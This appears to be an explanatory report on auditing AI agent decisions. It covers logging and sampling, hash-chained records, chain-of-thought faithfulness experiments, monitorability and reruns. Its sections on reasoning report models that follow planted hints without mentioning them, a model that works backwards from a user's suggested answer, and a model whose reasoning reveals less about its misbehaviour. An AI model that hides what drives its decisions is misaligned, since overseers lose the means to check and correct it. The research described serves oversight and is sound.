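A busy system can produce more traces than its operator wants to store. OpenTelemetry's software keeps all of them by default, but *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, documentation from the monitoring company Uptrace, recommends sampling as the first setting to change in a live system. An operator might keep 10% of traces, the example rate in Grafana's *Sampling*.

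In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to record it. Honeycomb explains that if the software skips a run, it never creates the entries, so nobody can recover them later. In tail sampling, the software waits until it has seen most or all of the trace, then keeps or discards all of it.

If head sampling kept 10% of runs, about nine in ten refunds would leave no trace. Nian and colleagues define their measures for a single run, so a shop that scored only the surviving traces would report a trace coverage of 0.8, while the average over all its runs would be about 0.08. Head sampling also chooses which runs to keep before the agent has looked up the delivery date, so it can't favour the runs an auditor cares about, such as a refund that breaks the 30-day rule. With tail sampling, which chooses after a run has finished, the shop could keep every run that includes a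 payment.

Sampling does not necessarily remove the personal data. Developers can attach their own code to send messages and outputs to separate storage, and OpenTelemetry recommends running that code whether or not sampling keeps the trace and whether or not content recording is switched on. A shop could therefore discard the trace of a refund but keep the customer's message, including the remark about her illness, with nothing to connect the message to the payment.

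### Events that never happened and events nobody recorded

Trace coverage and lifecycle coverage both divide by a count of what took place, which an auditor who has only the log doesn't know. If the log shows no approval, perhaps nobody approved the refund, which would be a breach of the rules, or perhaps someone did and the software failed to record it, which would be a logging fault.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for lifecycle coverage. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary, but leave the question open. The problem affects trace coverage just as much. A run in which nothing relevant happened can leave the same empty log as a run in which every action went unrecorded. Under the paper's convention, the first has a trace coverage of 1, because nothing is missing, and the second has a trace coverage of 0.

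If every payment entry had a compulsory field for who approved it, the value "nobody" would reveal a breach and a blank would reveal a recording fault. But this works only if the entry survives, and a crash can destroy the newest entries.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested how such crashes affect the records of Oathpost, software that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Oathpost adds each decision to a hash chain before returning it, and returns an error instead if it can't save the record. Shaw's test program kept its own list of every request and answer, caused 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full storage, and compared the list with the chain. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, no decision that Oathpost had returned was missing from the chain.

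For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each record before writing it to disk. Crashes then destroyed seven decisions that the test program had already received, at least one in each of the five runs. Every chain still passed verification because cutting off the newest entries leaves the earlier links intact, so a log can rank high on integrity and still be incomplete.

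The chain could also list actions that never happened. In the 70 main runs, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 arrived after Shaw's two-second limit. A program that had stopped waiting might not have carried out the action, so the auditor still needs the receipt.

Shaw could count the losses only because the test program kept a separate list. The shop could similarly compare its traces with the payment service's list of refunds. The auditor would then know the true number of payments, but not of approvals, unless the approval screen keeps its own log.

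### Evidence from code scans, live recording and lost logs

Nian and colleagues support their proposal with three studies, all using tools they helped build. None measures all five conditions on one working system. Similarly, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey, found that none of the agent benchmarks it catalogued tests the complete chain of records behind a result.

Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it, reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. Of these, 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but they say the findings do not measure auditability. For example, a project that checks every input could still keep no logs.

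Some of the findings may also be false alarms. A later version of Agent Audit produced 680 findings when it scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of security testing for agents, points out that scanning code can't establish whether anyone could trigger a flaw in a running agent. In the AgentLens tests, Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, which was not one of the six projects.

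The evidence on how much delay recording adds is more direct. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The software allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and adds the decision to a signed hash chain. Such a record would fill both gaps in the refund log, since it includes the arguments of each call and the result of each human review. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, the software added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls. A model call commonly takes one to 30 seconds, so users would not notice the added delay.

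That figure covers intercepting the call, sending it to the checking software and applying the rules. Yuan and colleagues do not list saving the record among the steps they timed. In Shaw's tests, saving took about 45% of the server's time for each decision when the system was lightly loaded. One customer organisation could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became too long. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a larger server might do better. Either rate would be ample for a refund desk, but perhaps not for a company running thousands of agents.

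The 8.3 milliseconds also exclude the wait for a person, which can last up to five minutes before the request expires. The software records only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that reached the payment service by another route would leave no entry.

When the logs are gone, an auditor may have only the text the agents produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover who wrote what when several agents contribute to one text. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys moves a window along the finished text, scores how well each stretch matches each key, and looks for where the best match changes.

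With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models dividing up the text without keys got less than a third right. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent got 73% to 77% right. The planted signals therefore added between 5 and 12 percentage points over the best method without them.

In a separate test, Nian, Cao and colleagues asked which agent had caused a failure, using transcripts from the Who&When benchmark. With names in the transcript, the answer was right in 33% to 54% of cases. With the names removed, it was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases when the transcript contained the planted signals, and in 0% to 4.2% when it didn't. An auditor can know exactly who wrote each sentence without knowing whose mistake caused the failure, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the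 80% range.

The method works only if every agent embeds its signal in the text as it writes. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against attempts to remove or forge it. If the shop used several agents, the method might show which of them drafted the email to the customer, but not who approved the refund or whether the payment went through, because neither field left a trace in the surviving text.

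Nian and colleagues also suggest that developers publish short answers to six questions, one for each condition and one about what happens when logs are missing. In their sample answers for the interception software, they acknowledge that it captures only part of the chain of responsibility and cannot recover lost records on its own.

### Why privacy is not a sixth condition

Nian and colleagues considered making privacy a sixth condition but rejected the idea. In their view, privacy limits how an organisation may collect, keep and redact evidence, but an auditor can reach a verdict without it. This seems right as a matter of definition, because a log that records customers' illnesses may break the law and still be auditable, even excellent, evidence.

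The drawback is that no score falls when a log contains too much. A shop that stored every message forever, including the remark about the illness, could pass all seven thresholds. It would need a separate test to identify data it should delete.

The measures allow some data minimisation, because fidelity counts only the fields that the auditor needs. Storing the remark does not raise fidelity unless someone lists it as one of those fields. How much this helps depends on which gap the shop closes. It could switch on content recording, or leave it off and add a complete entry for the approval.

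| | Log as it stands | With content recording | With an approval entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace coverage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Record fidelity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Decidable rules | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Customer data added | None | Name, address, remark about illness | A refund reference |

Content recording doubles the fidelity and stores everything the customer wrote, but the shop still can't check whether anyone approved her refund. The approval entry lets the shop check this using a reference number, a decision, a time and a code for the employee. For simple rules like this one, recording the approval is both more useful and more private than recording the content.

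The conflict returns when the auditor asks why the agent made an exception, or when the rule itself is about privacy. Nian and colleagues mention the rule that an agent "should not disclose information that could identify the customer", but their measures do not cover it because software can't check it from simple fields. An auditor would have to read the shop's email to check it against that rule, so the shop would have to keep the personal data to show that it had protected it. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and storing fingerprints of data instead of the data itself, but they have not established which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

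## Experiments on whether a model's written reasoning is its real reason

Suppose the shop stores the reasoning its model wrote during M3, and the auditor reads, "The customer was ill, so an exception to the 30-day rule is fair." The log proves that the model wrote this sentence before proposing the refund, but not that the illness led to the proposal. The model might propose a refund for anything under €100 and write whatever justification fits the case. This is one reason Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own account as the weakest evidence. To test how far such accounts can be trusted, researchers plant a reason of their own and check whether the model mentions it.

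### How a hint experiment works

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question:

1. Researchers put the question to the model without a hint and note the answer.
2. They add a hint that points to one option, often a wrong one, and ask again.
3. If the answer moves to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They search the written reasoning for any mention of the hint.

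If a model's answer changes when a hint is added, but its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the decision. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful.

The third step is hard because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) sampled two small models 500 times on each question without a hint, and 500 times with each of three hints, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)." Suppose a model picks option B in 10% of attempts without the hint and 60% with it. About five in six of the B answers given with the hint are then due to it, but nobody can tell which ones.

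A hint can also point to the right answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the hint "I think the answer is", followed by the correct option and a statement that the user wasn't sure. The study kept cases where the model answered incorrectly before the hint and correctly after it, and where its reasoning didn't refer to the hint. Only three cases were excluded for referring to it. In the remaining cases, a reader would see a correct answer with supporting reasoning and no sign that a user had supplied the answer.

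In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that planted features could bias a model's answer without appearing in the explanation it wrote. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave hints to models trained to reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Two later papers summarise its results differently, but both indicate that the models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports rates of faithful reasoning as low as 25% for some kinds of hint, while Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that less than 20% of the reasoning mentioned the hint.

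### What newer models leave out

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The 498 questions came with six kinds of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. The models chose the hint's wrong option 10,506 times, and Young searched their reasoning and final answers separately for words related to the hint.

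| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An organisation that kept only the final answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two thirds of these cases. Keeping the reasoning as well would have reduced that share to about 12%. Step-3.5-Flash had the highest share of cases in which the hint showed up only in the reasoning, at 94.7%. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained the words, but none of the 819 answers did.

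The 12% is probably too low, because a word search can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting its influence. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the search found a match in about 97% of cases, but an AI judge that read the full reasoning in a companion study rated only 53.9% of such cases as faithful. A model can write that a professor favours B, appear to check the question for itself and still choose B because of the professor. Young also counted every answer that matched the hint's option, which would include mistakes the model would have made without the hint.

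Agents get much of their information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning is as faithful about information from a tool as about information from the user. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on issues such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received a cue about the user's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the result of a tool call. Gema and colleagues then counted how many of the answers that followed the preference came with reasoning that recorded a decision to follow it.

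All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they read a plain summary. To find how often a cue works unrecorded, Gema and colleagues combine two rates:

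unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow a cue, and the cue's influence is recorded in the written reasoning for 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the cue with no record of its influence.

In the refund run, the order and the policy both reach the model through tools. Suppose the order record also contained a staff note that this customer writes bad reviews. The note could sway M3 without appearing in its reasoning. The trace would still contain the note in the tool's result, so the auditor could test its effect with a what-if replay. Telling the model to name its sources is less dependable. Such an instruction narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven of the 15 models, sometimes only because the reasoning about messages got worse.

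These results may not fully apply to working agents, because the models gave opinions and took no actions, and Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls for them. The exact rates also depend on which AI judge reads the reasoning, although the pattern was the same with a second judge.

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". A model may answer yes to both and give reasons each time. The paper also describes cases in which the reasoning contains nothing false but omits so much that a reader could not have predicted what the model did.

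### When the written steps do affect the answer

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against judging reasoning by whether it mentions a hint, because reasoning can omit the hint and still be faithful. A model might use the hint only to decide which option to check first, then settle the question by the check it writes out. Its written reasoning would be incomplete but would still show how it settled the question.

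Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its working (a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it. If the answer was wrong, the model had probably relied on the text.

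For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, the result varied with the difficulty of the task:

| Task set | Accuracy without interference | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Because the kind of alteration differed between the sets, Jia and Mu also compared the effects of the same five kinds on both. Each kind caused more errors on the hard reasoning tasks than on the knowledge questions. A second model showed the same trend, but it was much weaker in a third, which had learned to check its own work. A model that notices and corrects a planted mistake may still be relying on its written steps. The experiment also does not show whether those steps describe the computation inside the model, since a model can depend on text that describes its workings poorly.

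*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the written reasoning for a long reconciliation of accounts than to two sentences explaining a decision about a kettle, which the model could probably make without writing anything.

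Written reasoning is most useful as evidence of intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. If M3's reasoning read "the policy forbids this, but the employee rarely checks", the auditor would have good grounds to investigate, whatever else had influenced the model. The auditor could infer much less from the absence of such a sentence.

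### Reasoning without written steps

The more a model can work out without writing anything down, the less its written reasoning can be relied on to contain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, by comparing them with people on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 got half of the questions right that take a person about three minutes. That length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

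An employee can read the customer's message, look at the policy and decide on an exception in three minutes. Most decisions at a refund desk probably take an employee about that long, so the shop can't assume that its model needs to write out its reasons.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes of the trend. OpenAI could not directly measure, at every stage of a model's development, how much its reasoning gives away, so it instead measured how well the model performs without written reasoning and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. Performance without written reasoning improved as base models (models trained only to predict text) got better at prediction, and also with some changes to the models' architecture. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other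 models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Developers are also aiming for better prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that as models get better at prediction, they consistently become more able to work without written steps, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A model that could decide without written steps may still write its reasons down.

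Tests of OpenAI's model Astra suggest that the habit is changing as well. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside safety researchers also think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar decline across the models it tests before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

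The 2025 rates came from models that wrote out more of their work than newer models do, so an organization that upgrades its model may find that the same logging settings capture less of the reasoning.

### Full text, summary or encrypted item

An auditor can assess a model's written reasoning only if someone saved it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 receives the full text and can save it. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether the customer gets the full text, a summary or an encrypted version.

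A summary adds a second place where a reason can go missing. If the summary doesn't mention the illness, M3 may never have written about it, or the summary may have left it out, and the shop can't tell which. In Young's figures, more than half of the signs of a hint appeared only in the reasoning. A summary may preserve or lose such signs, depending on how the provider produces it.

The shop can't read an encrypted item, such as the one OpenAI's compaction returns, but the item may help show that nobody has altered the record. In a dispute, the shop would need the provider's help to read it, and the provider would need to have kept the key. The shop should record which of the three forms it received, because an auditor may otherwise mistake a provider's summary for the model's own words.

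### Tracing a computation inside the model

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the cause of an answer inside the model, without relying on what the model wrote. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the model's neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million units called features. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as "this number ends in 9". For one prompt at a time, they mapped which features influenced one another and the answer. They then suppressed some of those features in the original model to check whether its answer changed as they expected from the map.

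In one example, researchers asked a model for 36 + 59. Two computations ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the two computations they had found.

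Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do sums through a separate process. Nothing in training forces the two to match, so a mismatch need not be deception.

The model wrote that explanation after answering, but in another example it wrote its reasoning first. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine as though it had calculated it, but the map showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 64, the model did the calculation it described and was not influenced by the hint.

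Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from tracing for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are successes, and in the cosine case the researchers already suspected what they would find. Tracing also could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer. M3 would be harder for an auditor to trace because its input contains instructions, a message, an order and a policy.

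The method also requires someone to train the substitute network, interpret and group the features by hand, and run the follow-up experiments, all with access to the model's internals. Jia and Mu describe it as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. It could be worth the effort for one very serious incident, but not for an €80 refund.

A probe, a small classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's internal states (the numbers the model computes as it processes text), needs far fewer resources. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes could predict whether a model would use a planted hint before it had written any reasoning. The probes did as well as an AI monitor that read all the reasoning afterwards. But a probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, and predicting a response does not show what caused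 it. Jia and Mu's probes could predict how a model would respond to an altered step, but the response mostly stayed the same when the researchers pushed the internal states in the directions the probes had found.

### Storing internal states or computing them again

Tracing and probing both need internal states, which an ordinary trace doesn't contain. Storing them takes a great deal of space. Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each layer represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number and one list per layer:

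80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or 1.31 MB per token

Storing the internal states of a 100,000-token session would take 131 GB. The tokens themselves, stored as four-byte codes, would take 0.4 MB. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping the internal states for a year would cost about $31. A company could afford this for a single disputed session, but 10,000 sessions a day would add 1.3 million gigabytes each day. The 131 GB figure also leaves out some of what circuit tracing uses, such as the patterns by which the model moves information between tokens.

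A smaller model such as Gemma-2-9B, with 42 layers and a width of 3,584, needs only 0.3 MB per token, or 30 GB for the same session. Storing the states at only some token positions would also save space. Jia and Mu's probes used three positions, just before, at and just after the altered step, which would take about 4 MB for the 80-layer model. But it is hard to choose which positions to save before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

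The model's internal states usually don't need to be stored, because they can be recomputed from the tokens and the weights. Passing the recorded text through the model once gives the states at every position. The model doesn't have to choose any words, so the randomness in that choice has no effect. Tiny numerical differences from the original run may remain.

For this to work, the record must include every token the model read or wrote. A summary of the reasoning is not enough. It also requires the exact weights used that day, not a later version under the same name. By a common rule of thumb (12 × layers × width squared), a model of this shape has about 64 billion weights, which take up 129 GB. Archiving the whole model therefore takes about as much space as storing the internal states from one long session, and the same copy can be used for every session the model ran.

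A shop could keep such a copy if it runs an open-weight model. If it rents a hosted model, it has no access to the weights and may not have access to the reasoning either. Only the provider could then run the experiments, and only while it still had both the weights and the reasoning.

Recomputing the model's internal states requires the original wording, as a rerun does, because a pseudonymised or redacted message would give different states. Storing the states instead would not remove the privacy problem, because the model computed them from her message and they may reveal what it said.

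## Running a decision again: why a model's answers vary and what a rerun shows

A rerun makes the model generate a new answer, whereas recomputing internal states does not. Suppose the auditor sends the recorded input to M3 again and the model proposes refusing the refund, although the log shows that it originally proposed paying. Someone may have altered the log, but it could also be accurate, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

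Some of this variation is deliberate. For each new token, the model assigns a probability to every possible choice, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the answer repeatable, but the same input often still gives different answers.

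### How the order of a sum changes an answer

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

A model's probabilities come from a huge number of such sums. Adding the numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digits, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one is ranked first.

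Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that a model's answers vary between runs mainly because the number of requests the server handles at once varies. A common explanation is that GPUs, the chips that run most models, do thousands of calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. But when a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, even 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last digit.

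A server saves time by processing several users' requests in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone, the software splits the work between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If other rows can keep both processors busy, one processor adds the whole row as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two sums differ, so the answer to the shop's request can depend on how busy the server was, even though the calculation uses no other customer's text.

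### A thousand answers to the same question

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The most common version appeared 78 times, so a rerun would match any given record word for word at most about 8% of the time.

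Once two answers to the same request diverge, they seldom converge again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, the two answers matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no tokens matched between that difference and the next.

A model can word its solution differently and still reach the same conclusion. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text of the solution changed with the load on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. A decision about whether an illness justifies a late refund might change more often, because it is a matter of judgement and doesn't have one right answer as a mathematics problem does.

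*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers vary most between runs in models that reason before answering, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. The number and type of GPUs also affected the answers.

Differences between runs can grow further with agents because they act on what they have written. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each of two programming tasks 50 times, always choosing the most likely token. On one task, the longest run produced 7.67 times the average amount of text, and 31 of the 50 runs fell into loops of tool calls and text that made no progress. No runs on the other task fell into such loops.

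Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines whose order of addition depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

### What serving software offers in 2026

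Two popular open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version in the same month as the experiment. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode is off by default. It also works when the software draws tokens at random, if each request carries the same seed, a number that determines the random choices. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as a beta feature, which runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Its developers list the models they have tested.

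Both modes are slow. Xin and colleagues measured the time per token on several kinds of workload and found that the deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard settings. The largest slowdowns occurred on servers whose queues kept growing. A single deterministic request can also slow the others. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang generated 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 required a deterministic answer.

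The slowdown from making answers repeatable may shrink. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of the fast routines already add in a fixed order, and that results vary when the server switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that determine which routine the server uses. After the researchers tuned it to each workload, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. Operators would have to supply suitable routines and write the rules for choosing between them.

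The operator has to turn on deterministic mode before the model makes a decision. If M3 originally ran in the ordinary mode, its answer may have depended on a batch that nobody recorded, and a later run in deterministic mode could give a different answer. LLM-42 reduces the overhead of determinism by enforcing it only for requests that need it, such as those an auditor may want to check. It generates text at full speed, recomputes short stretches with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ.

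The shop can use these methods only if it runs the model itself or its provider offers them. Some providers are reducing customers' control. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, so customers using that version can't set the model to always choose the most likely token.

### What else has to stay the same

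Even a deterministic server repeats an answer only under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs are the same. Rerunning an agent requires more than matching these conditions.

| What to keep | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The auditor tests a newer model |
| Complete prompt | The model receives a fuller or shorter history than it did originally |
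| Settings, including any seed | The software draws different tokens |
| Serving software and hardware | Sums run in a different order |
| Tool results | The model receives today's data |
| Expert routing, in some models | Tokens pass through different parts of the network |

A rerun should use the settings in the request that the program sent. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, found that a set of older test runs had logged a temperature of zero for Claude models, although the requests had omitted the setting. A rerun at the logged temperature would have used different conditions from the original.

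Tool results are easy to supply when the auditor reruns only M3, whose input already contains the order and the policy. If the auditor reruns the whole agent, the model may make a tool call that the original agent never made, such as looking up the customer's earlier refunds, and the trace will have no result for it.

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The model that Pan and colleagues tested has 256 experts in each of 40 layers. The router selects experts by comparing scores, so a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert even if the text is identical.

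AgentReplay can record which experts handled each token and send the tokens to the same experts in a later run. Pan and colleagues built it to compare the speed of servers. It forces the model to produce the recorded text, so it can't test whether the model would make the same decision again. But a researcher could use such a record to send each token to its original experts when recomputing the internal states behind a decision.

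### When the model is no longer available

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, and requests to them on its own platforms now fail. The name of the retired Sonnet 4 version includes the date 14 May 2025, about 13 months earlier. A brokerage firm must keep order tickets for three years, so it could still have the ticket for an agent's trade long after losing access to the model that proposed it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, which leaves time to rerun decisions already in dispute but doesn't help with disputes that arise after retirement.

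Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi relays the objection that this makes preservation depend on the company's survival, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if it fails.

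A developer can keep a model's weights without giving anyone else access to them. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date. It has made an exception for one retired model. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still use Opus 3 and developers can request access, but the company has not promised this for every future model. An exact rerun would need the old serving software and compatible hardware as well as the weights, so a shop that archives an open-weight model should archive the software with it.

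### How often agents repeat their decisions and steps

An agent that words its answer differently may still take the same steps and reach the same decision. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents*, last revised in October 2026, measures these separately across 2,957 runs by seven models on two sets of invented cases.

In one set of cases, the agent received an alert about a transaction and could dismiss, investigate or escalate it. It had tools for checking sanctions, retrieving a customer's profile and calculating a risk score. In the other set, the agent received a faulty financial record and could fix, quarantine or escalate it. Its six tools included searches of reference data and earlier fixes. Each case ran eight times on models on local computers and three times on hosted models.

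The table gives the percentage of cases in which every repeat agreed. "Tools" means the agent called the same set of tools each time, and "order" means it called them in the same sequence, including any repeated calls.

| Model | Repeats | Alerts: decision | Alerts: tools | Alerts: order | Records: decision | Records: tools | Records: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
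| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 88 | 66 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 98 | 44 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

Most sets had 50 cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's had only 44 alerts and Claude Opus 4's had only 25 records. The seventh model, Granite 3.3, gave the same answer to each alert on every run but never called a tool.

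On the faulty records, most models repeated their decisions more often than their steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, used the same tools every time on 88% of alerts but reached the same decision every time on only 68%, so its tool calls alone would not have been enough to predict its decisions.

These figures do not rank the models by reliability, because the settings and number of repeats differed, and a model that always makes the same mistake would score 100%. The recorded decisions may also contain errors. *DFAH-Bench* reports that when the older test software failed to read a model's answer, it could enter a default decision without recording that it had done so.

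For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran the same two kinds of task in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The new records include each tool call's arguments and results, and the new measure gives partial credit:

agreement on a case = repeats with the most common result ÷ all repeats

If three repeats give the same decision but two different tool sequences, agreement is 1 on the decision and 2/3 on the sequence. The table shows average agreement, which is not directly comparable with the figures for older models.

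| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, order, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

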